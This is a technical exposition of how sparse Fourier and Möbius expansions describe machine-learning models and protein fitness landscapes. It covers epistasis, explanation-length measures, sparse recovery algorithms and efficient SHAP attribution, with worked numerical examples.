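Real networks have finite width, and their weights can move further during training than the theory assumes, but experiments support a low-degree tendency in them too. *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias* (2023), an earlier paper by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, reports this tendency for networks trained on zero-one inputs. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports it for fully connected networks and transformers, though its proof covers only simple linear models. The bias can cause wrong predictions. If a feature never varies in the training data, its interaction with another feature looks exactly like an effect of the other feature alone, and the network tends to learn the simpler version.

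Low degree is also weak evidence that a function has few terms. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) describes networks as naturally biased towards "dense and low-frequency" expansions, which have many terms of low degree. A function of degree 3 on the 236 sites of avGFP can have about 2.2 million terms. Whether a particular network has a short expansion therefore has to be measured, and the next section reports such measurements for protein models.

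*An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* finds that the functions underlying tabular data are often irregular, which makes them a poor match for networks biased toward smooth ones. Irregularity in a single column doesn't prevent a model from being sparse. If income is one-hot encoded in ten bands, even a very jagged income curve needs at most 11 terms. Irregular interactions between columns require more terms.

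### Four nucleotides and twenty amino acids

A DNA site has four possible values, and a protein site has 20. We can extend the expansion to q values by replacing −1 with a complex number ω whose powers cycle through q points on the unit circle. For nucleotides ω is i, the square root of −1, with powers 1, i, −1 and −i. We number the values at each site from 0 to q − 1, and each term becomes

ω^(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ)

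where each kⱼ is also a whole number from 0 to q − 1. The degree of a term is the number of sites with a non-zero kⱼ. With q = 2 this is the binary expansion again.

For the four varied sites of GB1, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 terms, the same as the number of variants.

| Sites involved | Number of terms |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 76 |
| 2 | 2,166 |
| 3 | 27,436 |
| 4 | 130,321 |

The 80-column one-hot encoding has far more possible terms than the 20-value expansion, but it can describe some effects with fewer terms. Suppose fitness rises only when one site has alanine and another has glycine. In one-hot columns, this effect is an AND of two features, which has 4 terms. In the 20-value expansion, picking out one amino acid at a site takes 20 terms, so picking out the pair takes 400.

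The number of terms also depends on how the letters are numbered. If A, C, G and T are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the single term (−1)^x separates the purines (A and G) from the pyrimidines (C and T). If C and G swap numbers, the same distinction takes two terms. Renumbering doesn't change which sites interact or how much variance each group of sites accounts for, so degree is more stable than the number of terms.

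### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

Binary functions have another common expansion, the Möbius transform, whose terms are ANDs. It writes the worked example as

1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 8x₁x₂

This has four terms, where the Fourier expansion has two. For functions of ten features, the difference can be extreme in either direction.

| Function of ten binary features | Fourier terms | Möbius terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
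| 1 if all ten are 1, otherwise 0 | 1,024 | 1 |
| +1 if an even number are 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| how many of them are 1 | 11 | 10 |

The first function isn't approximately sparse either. All its Fourier coefficients have the same size, so no small group of them captures most of the variance.

The choice of basis matters less when each interaction involves few features. On binary features, a function has the same degree in both expansions, and each term of degree d in one becomes at most 2ᵈ terms in the other. For trees of depth 3, switching basis therefore multiplies the number of terms by at most 8.

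*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) measures Möbius sparsity for individual predictions, marking each feature as kept (1) or removed (0), as SHAP does. For one of the models tested, a boosted tree ensemble for breast cancer diagnosis with about 20 features, a few thousand of the about a million possible Möbius terms were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly.

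Möbius terms are easier to read because each describes the extra effect of having certain features together. However, they are not orthogonal, which makes them sensitive to noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reports that the Möbius algorithm failed in practice for this reason, and uses the Fourier basis instead.

For a model with ten features, the Möbius coefficient for all ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of about 0.01, the coefficient's error is about 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 0.01/√1,024 = 0.0003.

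### A sparse model and a sparse explanation

A k-sparse model's k terms determine its output for every input. The model can still be hard to read, since 2,101 terms are too many for a loan applicant to get through, and an ensemble with that many terms may use every column in the table. It is also possible to give a short explanation of one decision by a model that has no short description.

The Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV, measures how short an explanation of one decision can be. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines two versions by comparing an applicant with a reference profile that gets the opposite decision. SEV− is the smallest number of the applicant's features that we must replace with reference values to reverse the decision. SEV+ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that we must insert into the reference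 profile to get the applicant's decision.

On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the average SEV− was between 1.29 and 1.74 for four types of model, even though three of them used as many as 20 features. On income data, a linear model in which 88% of the coefficients were zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. Linear models that Sun and colleagues trained for low SEV+ reached 1.00, even though none of their coefficients were zero.

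An SEV− of 1 guarantees that one particular replacement reverses this decision. The guarantee depends on the reference profile, doesn't cover other applicants, and doesn't ensure that the altered profile is realistic. If the explanation must leave out features that people can't change, there may be no explanation. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and gender from explanations of a model of reoffending risk, 34% of the high-risk predictions couldn't be reversed by any combination of the remaining replacements.

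A low SEV is also not evidence of a simple model. Suppose a classifier takes 20 binary features and we choose each of its 2²⁰ outputs by tossing a coin, which makes its Fourier expansion about as dense as possible. If an applicant differs from the reference profile on all 20 features, replacing any one of them with its reference value has a 50% chance of reversing the decision. All 20 replacements fail only about once in a million cases, so SEV− is almost always 1 for such an applicant.

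A sparse model can also need long explanations. For example, a score that counts ten warning signs has only 11 Fourier terms. But if a lender refuses anyone with at least one sign, an applicant with all ten must correct every one to be approved, so SEV− is 10.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose a different kind of short explanation, which also works for numerical predictions. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and look for a weighted sum that uses at most k features and exactly equals the prediction being explained. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt-to-income ratio and +11 to a short credit history. SHAP values also have the right total, but the k largest alone generally would not.

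Koriche and colleagues judge such an explanation by its relevance error, which is a quarter of the average squared difference between 8% and the rates the model gives to other applicants with the same weighted sum. Here, those are the applicants who also have a low debt ratio and a short credit history. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in the worst case, so the researchers minimize the fidelity error instead. The fidelity error is a quarter of the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, over random neighbours of the applicant.

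To generate a neighbour, they flip each feature independently with a probability set by a parameter σ. Larger values of σ keep the neighbours closer to the applicant. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

At σ = 2, a neighbour keeps each feature with probability 0.88 and matches the applicant on both explained features about 78% of the time. The weighted sum is exactly 8% on those neighbours, so the average error on them is at most about 1.3 times the overall fidelity error. With five explained features, this factor is 1.9 at σ = 2 and 32 at σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely.

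This holds for any black-box model, sparse or not, but is useful only if the fidelity error is small. For the coin-toss classifier, no short weighted sum predicts the neighbours well unless nearly all of them are copies of the applicant. The guarantee is also one-sided, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and a high fidelity error. It covers only an average over neighbours, some of whom may be unrealistic because their features vary independently. The weights in the interest-rate example predict a rate of −8% for someone with a high debt ratio and a long credit history.

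## Are protein landscapes and the models trained on them sparse?

A protein's measured landscape and a model trained on it are different functions, and either can be sparse without the other. A model trained on few measurements may miss most of the interactions in a complicated landscape, while a flexible model of a simple landscape may add interactions by fitting experimental noise. Attribution methods query the model, so they need only the model to be sparse, but most of the evidence is about landscapes.

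### All combinations of 13 mutations

Poelwijk and colleagues measured all 8,192 combinations of the 13 Entacmaea mutations, so they could calculate every interaction term directly. They averaged each term over all combinations of the other mutations, which makes it a Fourier coefficient up to a scaling factor. Only 260 terms were too large for measurement error to explain (P < 0.01). Most of these involved three or four mutations, and some involved as many as seven.

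| Terms kept | R² on the measured brightness |
| --- | --- |
| all 260 significant terms | 0.98 |
| the 81 largest | 0.96 |
| the 48 largest | 0.94 |
| all 92 terms with at most two mutations | 0.87 |

This landscape is approximately sparse, since fewer than 1% of the terms reproduce it well. It includes important interactions among three or more mutations, since the 48 largest terms reproduce it better than all 92 terms of order two or less. 11 of the 13 mutations take part in at least one significant term, so irrelevant mutations alone don't explain the sparsity.

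### Predicting the number of terms from structure

Protein landscapes may be sparse because amino acids interact mainly when they touch in the folded protein. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022) use this idea in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning* to predict how many terms a landscape needs. In their model, each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own amino acid and those at neighbouring sites. The sizes of these contributions are random, but the protein's three-dimensional structure determines which sites are neighbours.

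A Fourier term can then be non-zero only if all its sites belong to a single neighbourhood. Suppose there are 13 sites with two possible amino acids each, and every site touches at most three others. Each neighbourhood has at most four sites, which allows at most 157 non-zero terms out of 8,192:

| Sites in the term | Largest possible number of terms |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 × 6 = 78 |
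| 3 | 13 × 4 = 52 |
| 4 | 13 × 1 = 13 |

Contacts therefore predict few non-zero terms, though these may include interactions among three or four sites. The number of measurements needed to recover a sparse function grows roughly in proportion to its number of non-zero terms. Brookes and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how many measurements it would take to recover two protein landscapes and one RNA landscape, and the estimates were close to the numbers required.

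*An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* (Faure, Lehner and colleagues, 2024) also found that both pairwise and higher-order interactions were more common between sites in physical contact. But contacts don't explain every interaction. In the Entacmaea protein, the mutation V45A is far from the part that emits light and changes brightness by only −0.08 on average, yet its three-way interaction with Y197R and F143S averages −0.29.

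### How additive effects can look like interactions

Many experiments measure a quantity with a floor and a ceiling. For example, the fraction of protein molecules bound to a target can't go below 0 or above 1. Faure and Lehner (2024), in *MoCHI*, describe a simple thermodynamic model in which this fraction is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where the score s is higher when binding is energetically more favourable. Mutations may have additive effects on s, but the curve bends them before anyone measures p.

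Suppose the natural protein has a score of 4, and each of three mutations lowers the score by 3 regardless of the others.

| Mutations present | Score | Fraction bound | Change due to the last mutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | −0.61 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

The scores contain no interactions, but the second mutation reduces binding more than twice as much as the first. Starting from the natural protein, the pairwise interaction between any two mutations is −0.61 − (−0.25) = −0.36. If the third mutation is already present, it is −0.11 − (−0.61) = +0.50. The three-way interaction is the difference between these, 0.86, which is most of p's range.

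Biologists call this effect global or non-specific epistasis, because it depends on the size of the combined effect and not on which amino acids are involved. Specific epistasis involves particular amino acids, such as two with opposite charges that attract each other. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) says that models of global epistasis assume the output of a sparse hidden function passes through a curve that only rises.

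The curve can also hide real interactions. If a specific interaction lowered the triple mutant's score by another 3, the fraction bound would fall from 0.007 to 0.0003, a change that few experiments could detect.

Interaction values also depend on the reference sequence. In the example, the pairwise interaction is −0.36 relative to the natural protein and +0.50 relative to a protein that already carries the third mutation. Fourier coefficients use the average over both, which is 0.07. When Poelwijk and colleagues instead measured interactions relative to the blue parent alone, they found 31 significant terms, which predicted brightness slightly worse than always guessing the mean (R² = −0.04).

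Fourier coefficients are also less noisy than Möbius ones because they are averages. With 13 mutations, a pairwise interaction calculated for one combination of the other 11 has twice the random error of a single measurement. Averaging the interaction over all 2,048 combinations reduces its error to about 4% of a single measurement's.

Some noise remains, and most of it looks like higher-order epistasis. Independent measurement errors of equal size spread evenly over all the Fourier coefficients. In the Entacmaea data, 8,100 of the 8,192 coefficients involve three or more mutations, so about 99% of the noise variance would appear in them.

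### A dispute over twenty landscapes

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that earlier studies overestimated epistasis for these reasons. They reanalysed 20 datasets with 3 to 16 variable sites and 32 to 160,000 possible variants. They fitted models with terms up to a chosen order to each dataset, with and without an S-shaped curve like the one above. The table gives the median R² on held-out data.

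| Highest order included | Without the curve | With the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the curve, single-site and pairwise effects explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. The landscapes were also sparse, with between 6 and 44 terms enough for an R² of 0.9 in every dataset except GB1. That exception isn't surprising, since Wu and colleagues chose GB1's four sites for their interactions.

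The curve made the largest difference for an antibody, CR9114, tested against influenza B. Only 81 of its 65,536 variants, which combine 16 mutations, bound detectably. Additive effects explained 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it. The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because, with so few binding variants, Park and colleagues held out repeat measurements of the same variants instead of new variants.

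Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced several of the datasets, replied in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They dispute both the comparison of methods and the conclusion.

Park and colleagues compared their method with one that calculates interactions by subtracting individual measurements from a reference. According to Dupic and colleagues, most of the original studies instead used least-squares regression, which averages over many variants even when its coefficients are defined relative to a natural sequence. Dupic and colleagues prove that, for sites with two possible amino acids, this regression and Park and colleagues' method make identical predictions at every order, as long as neither penalizes large coefficients. The two methods divide the same landscape into different terms, so the number of terms depends on the method as well as the landscape.

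Dupic and colleagues mainly object that explained variance is a poor measure of importance. For CR9114 binding to an H1 influenza protein, cross-validation favoured a model with fifth-order terms, some as large as 0.5, about 100 times their estimated error. In a simulated landscape, they gave third-order terms the same total size as pairwise and single-site terms, yet including the third-order terms raised the explained variance only slightly.

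The three-mutation example shows how this can happen. Its three-way interaction is 0.86, but the corresponding Fourier term accounts for only 9% of the variance. Dropping that term leaves a surrogate with an R² of 0.91:

| Mutations present | True fraction bound | Surrogate without the three-way term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

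The second mutation does far more damage than the first, but the surrogate ranks the first as the most damaging (−0.47, versus −0.40 for the second). Despite its high R², the surrogate would badly mislead a biologist choosing which mutations to combine.

Park and colleagues looked for individual variants with strong higher-order effects by counting those whose measurement differed from the pairwise model's prediction by more than 20% of the full range. They found none in six datasets and between 0.02% and 2% of variants in the others. This rules out frequent large errors, but the surrogate above would pass the same test despite being wrong by about 0.11 for every variant.

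Dupic and colleagues also question the curve. They simulated a landscape of 12 sites with additive effects, four strong pairwise interactions and no global curve. When they fitted an additive model, its errors formed a bend that looked like the effect of a limit in the measuring instrument. Correcting for that bend would have hidden the real interactions. They see little reason to expect a curve when the measured quantity is a binding energy, as it is in several of the datasets.

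The influenza B data are consistent with two explanations. Each mutation may improve binding by a fixed amount, with most variants still binding too weakly to detect, or binding may need several contacts at once, so that no single mutation helps without the others. Measurements at the detection limit can't distinguish these explanations. Which one is correct matters for biology, but a model that predicts the measured values has the same outputs, and therefore the same Fourier coefficients, in either case.

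### Low-order but dense

A landscape can also be low-order without being sparse. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, studied a reconstructed ancestor of the proteins that respond to steroid hormones. They tested all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four sites that help the protein recognize DNA, using two DNA sequences. They classified each variant as a strong, weak or null activator, then fitted a score that determines the probability of each class.

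Interactions among three sites accounted for only 2% of the variance in the score. But explaining 99% of the variance took more than 7,000 of the nearly 69,000 possible terms. These included the effect of every amino acid at every site and more than 80% of the pairwise terms. Most of the individual effects were small, and a protein needed favourable amino acids at three or all four sites to be a strong activator.

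The contrast with the 6 to 44 terms in Park and colleagues' analysis is partly due to method. They set a target of 90% accuracy, and explaining the last few percent of the variance can take many small terms. They also used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, whereas Metzger and colleagues used one that shrinks coefficients without removing them. Even so, the many pairwise effects are consistent with the biology, because the functional sequences were very diverse.

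Metzger and colleagues' model predicted the correct class for 99.5% of variants. But only about 1.4% of the protein–DNA combinations were active, so always predicting "null" would be correct about 98.6% of the time. The model's fit to the rare active variants therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

### What trained models contain

Evidence about a landscape also applies to a model if the model is accurate on all variants. The mean squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their Fourier coefficients. So if a model of the 13 Entacmaea sites explains 95% of the variance across all 8,192 variants, the squared differences between its coefficients and the landscape's add up to 5% of that variance.

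This argument fails for the 80-column GB1 encoding because almost none of its possible inputs correspond to a protein, and the landscape doesn't constrain the model's outputs on the rest. It also fails when a model is accurate only near the natural sequence.

A model can be much simpler than the landscape it predicts. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) examined ProteinMPNN, a network that scores amino acid sequences for a given protein structure. It compared measured pairwise interactions with those in the model's scores for 535,917 pairs of mutations in GB1. One common way to score a mutant is to run the network once on the natural protein and add up the scores of the substitutions, which makes the predictions additive by construction. Rescoring each mutation in the presence of the other allows interactions, but it recovered little of the measured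 pairwise signal and predicted the fitness of single and double mutants less accurately than the sum did.

Attribution is easy for the additive scores, even though the protein itself has interactions. The explanation would be faithful to the model but couldn't reveal an interaction that the model doesn't contain.

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, separated the predictions of small GB1 models by interaction order. They trained the models on 424 variants with at most two mutations. They then took sets of 16 variants, in which each of the four sites has either its natural amino acid or one alternative, and calculated each set's Fourier coefficients once from the measurements and once from the model's predictions. The table gives the R² between the two lists of coefficients, averaged over 20 training runs for the networks.

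| Model | One site | Two sites | Three sites | Four sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive regression | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Standard network | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Network with nonlinear encoding of each site | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The networks learned useful pairwise interactions, some three-way interactions and almost no four-way interactions. Adding two more layers to the standard network raised its three-way score by 0.22, so the limit depends partly on the network's capacity. Because the training data contained no triple mutants, any success with three-way interactions is extrapolation.

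However, these scores measure whether the model's interactions are correct, not how large they are. A network with large but wrong four-way terms would also score badly, so the table doesn't establish that the networks are low-order. Explaining them would require the sizes of their coefficients.

The evidence on larger models is more mixed. ESM-2 is a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in natural sequences. In *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) calculated Fourier coefficients of its outputs for 228 small landscapes in three proteins. Most landscapes had ten sites, each with either its natural amino acid or one randomly chosen alternative, so each of these landscapes took only 1,024 queries.

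They calculated the share of terms up to fifth order that exceeded a threshold. They also averaged the orders of the terms, giving larger terms more weight.

| Protein | Average share of terms above the threshold | Average order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TP53, a tumour suppressor | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Green fluorescent protein | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| GB1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

A landscape of ten sites has 638 terms up to fifth order, so a share of 0.5 means about 320 terms. In GB1, the share ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the sites and the substitutions, so the same model can be sparse for one region of a protein and dense for another. But the threshold was chosen empirically, and many terms above it may be small, so a landscape that counts as dense may still be approximated well with fewer terms. When Tsui and Aghazadeh allowed all 20 amino acids at ten GB1 sites, a sparse recovery algorithm found mostly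 single-site terms and reached an R² of about 0.7.

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT-FMIB*, later measured how strongly ESM-2's internal representations at each layer were related to GB1's measured interactions. In the first run, the final layer had lost more of the peak signal for three- and four-way interactions than for single-site and pairwise effects, with a difference of −0.107. Repeating the whole procedure shrank the difference to −0.017, and another reasonable way of evaluating the same results made it +0.015. They conclude that the question is open. Even a stable result wouldn't show whether the model's outputs are sparse, because a network can hold information internally that its predictions don't use.

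Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, found that models predict fitness less accurately on landscapes with more epistasis. Accurate models are therefore harder to build for strongly epistatic proteins, so inferring a model's sparsity from the landscape's is least reliable for these proteins.

### What low order and few terms make possible

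If a model is low-order, an analyst can list all its possible terms in advance and estimate their coefficients by ordinary regression on the model's outputs for queried inputs. This is easy for small problems, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of features.

| Model inputs | Possible terms up to second order |
| --- | --- |
| 13 binary sites (Entacmaea) | 92 |
| 236 binary sites (avGFP) | 27,967 |
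| 100 sites with 20 amino acids each | about 1.8 million |

If the pairwise effects are as dense as in the ancient transcription factor, most of those 1.8 million terms could matter, and low order alone wouldn't make the model easy to explain. Each term would still be easy to interpret, because it concerns only one site or one pair.

If a model has few terms, an analyst can store it compactly and calculate attributions from a short list, even when some terms involve seven mutations. But finding those terms among all the possible ones can be hard. Park and colleagues needed more than 16,000 randomly chosen variants to identify the antibody's effects on influenza B binding, although ten additive effects explained 90% of the variance. Nearly all the variants gave the same reading, at the measurement floor, so they carried little information. Another antibody landscape of the same size, with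 almost no variants at the floor or ceiling, required only 99 variants. An investigator who queries a model can choose inputs away from the floor, if they know which inputs those are.

Omitting small terms changes attributions less than it changes the predicted effects of specific mutations. In the three-mutation example, dropping the three-way term changes each prediction by 0.11. SHAP with a uniform background splits that error equally among the three mutations, so each SHAP value is off by 0.04. But the predicted effect of adding one mutation is off by 0.22, because adding it reverses the sign of the missing term.

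The analyst can also make a model sparser by undoing a known curve, as when converting a classifier's probabilities to log-odds. In the same example, converting p back to s reduces the Fourier terms from eight to four. The conversion works poorly near the curve's floor and ceiling, where a tiny error in p becomes a large error in s. The attribution also now explains the score rather than binding. Each mutation has a fixed effect of −3 on the score, but how much binding it removes still depends on which other mutations are present.

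## How are the terms found and turned into attributions?

Querying every possible input gives all the Fourier coefficients, and regression on a list of candidate terms takes fewer queries. Neither is practical when a model has many features and its interactions may involve more than two or three of them. Sparse recovery algorithms don't need every input or a candidate list. They query inputs in a pattern that sums the coefficients into a small number of groups, called bins, and then identify the term that produced each bin's total.

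### Bins, shifts and peeling

The running example, f = −χ₁ + 2χ₁₂, has outputs 1, −3, −1 and 3 at the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). An analyst who doesn't know its terms can hold x₁ at 0 and query both values of x₂, which gives 1 and −3. Half their sum is −1, and half their difference is 2.

These two numbers are the bin totals. While x₁ stays at 0, a term that contains feature 1 behaves like the same term without it. Half the sum is therefore the coefficient of {1} plus the constant, and half the difference is the coefficient of {1,2} plus that of {2}. To separate the coefficients in each total, the analyst sets x₁ to 1 and repeats the two queries, which reverses the sign of every term that contains feature 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

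| Held fixed | Outputs | Half the sum | Half the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 0 | 1, −3 | −1 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | −1, 3 | 1 | −2 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | −3, 3 | 0 | −3 |

In the first two rows, both totals change sign but keep their size, so each bin holds one term, and both terms contain feature 1. The terms are {1}, with coefficient −1, and {1,2}, with coefficient 2.

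The last two rows hold x₂ fixed and vary x₁. Half the difference goes from 1 to −3 when x₂ shifts. A single term could only have stayed at 1 or become −1, so the bin must hold at least two terms, which is called a collision. The coefficient of {1,2} is already known from the other grouping, and it contributes 2 to the bin before the shift and −2 after it. Subtracting these contributions, a step called peeling, leaves −1 both times, so the remaining term has coefficient −1 and doesn't contain feature 2. Each term removed this way may leave another bin with only one term, which the analyst can then identify and subtract.

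### Recovery with many features

This procedure uses all four possible inputs when there are two features, but with 80 features it can use far fewer than all the possible inputs. However, holding most features fixed is a poor way to form the bins. If the analyst varied just 8 of the 80 columns in GB1, every term built only from the other 72 would fall into the same bin, including 72 single-feature terms.

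Tsui and colleagues therefore choose the pattern at random, as do Kang and colleagues in *SPEX*. For binary features, the pattern can be thought of as eight switches, each of which always flips the same random half of the features. The analyst queries the model at all 256 settings of the switches and computes 256 bin totals. A term's bin depends on which switches flip an odd number of its features, so any two terms share a bin with probability 1/256. If the model has 50 terms, each has at least an 81% chance of being alone in its bin. With three independent sets of switches, the chance that a term shares its bin in all three is below 1%.

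The shifts then identify the features in each term. Shifting one column at a time takes 80 shifts, or about 62,000 queries in total for three sets of switches. Shifting several columns at once can reduce this number. If every term had only one feature, seven shifts would be enough. The analyst would number the columns in binary and, in each shift, flip all the columns whose number has a 1 in a given position. The pattern of sign changes would give the feature's number. Kang and colleagues extend this idea to terms with up to five features by using an error-correcting code, which is designed to locate a few flipped bits in a transmission. This takes about five times as many shifts as the single-feature case, or roughly 25,000 queries in total.

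A collision can look like a single term. Suppose a bin holds −1 + χ₁ + χ₂ and every feature starts at 0. Its total is 1, and shifting either x₁ or x₂ changes it to −1, just as it would for the single term χ₁₂. Shifting both features at once gives −3 for the collision but 1 for the single term. Such coincidences are plausible in tree models because logical rules produce terms of equal size, so extra shifts are a worthwhile check.

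Terms with small coefficients are also hard to recover. Suppose 50 terms capture 99% of a model's variance and the rest scatter at random over 256 bins, changing each bin's total by about 0.6% of the model's standard deviation. A term that accounts for 1% of the variance has a coefficient of 10% of the standard deviation and stands out clearly, but one that accounts for 0.01% has a coefficient of 1% and is easy to miss.

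The theory often assumes that the non-zero terms are scattered at random. Kang and colleagues make this assumption for the Möbius algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, but point out that real terms may be correlated, so finding one would help locate others. For example, an AND of three features contains all the smaller terms that those features can form. An algorithm that used these correlations could need fewer queries.

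SHAP zero, the algorithm of Tsui and colleagues, finds s terms over n sites with a number of queries proportional to s·n² and a running time proportional to s·n³. With 1,000 terms and ten protein sites, s·n² is 100,000, compared with about 10¹³ possible sequences. FourierSHAP, the method of Gorji and colleagues, uses an earlier recovery algorithm for binary features by Amrollahi and others. For s terms and n features, that algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to s·n, or to s·d·log n if no term has more than d features. These formulas omit constant factors, which can be large.

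The queries cover the whole space of inputs, including unrealistic ones. With one-hot columns, the switches mostly produce impossible inputs, so the recovered coefficients depend on how the model responds to those inputs, even if the analyst only wants to explain real proteins.

An analyst who can open the file of a tree model needs no queries. If a tree splits on feature i at its root, its output is

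f(x) = ½(1 + χᵢ) f_left(x) + ½(1 − χᵢ) f_right(x)

where f_left is the branch for xᵢ = 0 and f_right the branch for xᵢ = 1. Starting at the leaves and applying this rule at each split gives the exact coefficients of each tree, and adding them up gives those of the ensemble.

### SHAP values with a uniform background

Once the terms are known, we can explain them one at a time by linearity. With a uniform background, if any feature in S is missing, it takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. These two values give the term c_S χ_S opposite signs, so the term averages to zero. If every feature in S is present, the term has its actual value, c_S χ_S(x).

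This is one of the elementary games from Shapley's proof, so the features in S split the payoff equally and each gets c_S χ_S(x)/|S|. Adding up the terms gives

φᵢ(x) = Σ over S containing i of c_S χ_S(x) / |S|

For the running example, x₁ gets the whole of −χ₁ and half of 2χ₁₂, while x₂ gets the other half.

| Input | −χ₁ | 2χ₁₂ | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
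| (0,0) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The values match those calculated earlier from the definition, and each sum equals the model's output because the average output is zero. This formula sums only over the model's terms, while the original sums over every subset of features. Explaining an ensemble with 2,101 terms, each with at most three features, takes a few thousand additions, however many columns the table has.

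*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) gives a formula for a general orthonormal basis. This formula also avoids the exponential sum when the model is sparse. The paper also bounds the error from dropping terms, which matters when the recovered expansion is only approximate.

### SHAP values with any background

Lenders rarely want a uniform background, because it weights implausible combinations of features as heavily as common ones. FourierSHAP works with any background dataset. To see how, we can compare the explained input x with one background row b for a single term.

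Let m be the number of features in S on which x and b differ. SHAP moves from b to x by switching features in random order, and switching any of these m features reverses the term's sign. The m features are interchangeable, so each is attributed 1/m of the term's total change. Other features don't affect the term, so their attribution from it is zero.

If m is even, the sign reverses an even number of times and ends where it began. The total change is zero, and every feature's share is zero. If m is odd, the term changes from c_S χ_S(b) to −c_S χ_S(b), and each of the m features gets −2c_S χ_S(b)/m. Gorji and colleagues reach the same result by counting how many positive and negative contributions cancel in Shapley's sum. Averaging over the background dataset D gives their formula:

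φᵢ(x) = −(2/|D|) × Σ over S containing i of c_S × Σ over b of χ_S(b)/m

The inner sum includes only those rows b that differ from x on feature i and for which m is odd.

Here is the calculation for the running example at (0,0), one background row at a time.

| Background row | x₁'s share of −χ₁ | x₁'s share of 2χ₁₂ | x₂'s share of 2χ₁₂ | SHAP values of x₁, x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
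| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0, 4 |
| (1,0) | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| (1,1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2, 0 |

In the last row, both features differ, so the interaction term has m = 2 and contributes nothing. Averaging the four rows gives 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the uniform result. If the background instead contained (0,1) and (1,1) in equal numbers, the values would be −1 and 2. Changing the background requires no new queries, because the model's coefficients stay the same.

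Computing a full list of SHAP values takes a number of operations proportional to n·|D|·k. With 80 features, 100 background rows and 2,000 terms, that is about 16 million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The operations for different terms and rows are independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once. With the same background rows, KernelSHAP would query the model more than 200,000 times for each explanation, because it combines over 2,000 subsets with each of the 100 rows.

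FastSHAP also does most of its computation in advance, by training a neural network to output SHAP values directly. Gorji and colleagues note that changing the background requires training a new network. They also found that enlarging the network didn't reliably improve its accuracy, whereas recovering more Fourier terms brings the surrogate closer to the model.

### Twenty letters and the Möbius route

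Each site has 20 possible values, so SHAP zero's terms are the complex waves introduced earlier. Shifting a site by one letter multiplies a term by a power of ω instead of reversing its sign, and that power shows how the term depends on the site. Bins and peeling otherwise work as before.

Tsui and colleagues then convert the waves into a Möbius expansion centred on the protein they want to explain. Each term M(K) belongs to a set K of specific substitutions, such as alanine to glycine at one site and valine to lysine at another. M(K) measures the effect of making all the substitutions in K together, beyond the effects of every smaller set. For two substitutions, this is their pairwise epistasis.

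With q letters per site, the SHAP value of site j is

φⱼ(x) = −Σ over K that change site j of M(K) / (|K| × q^|K|)

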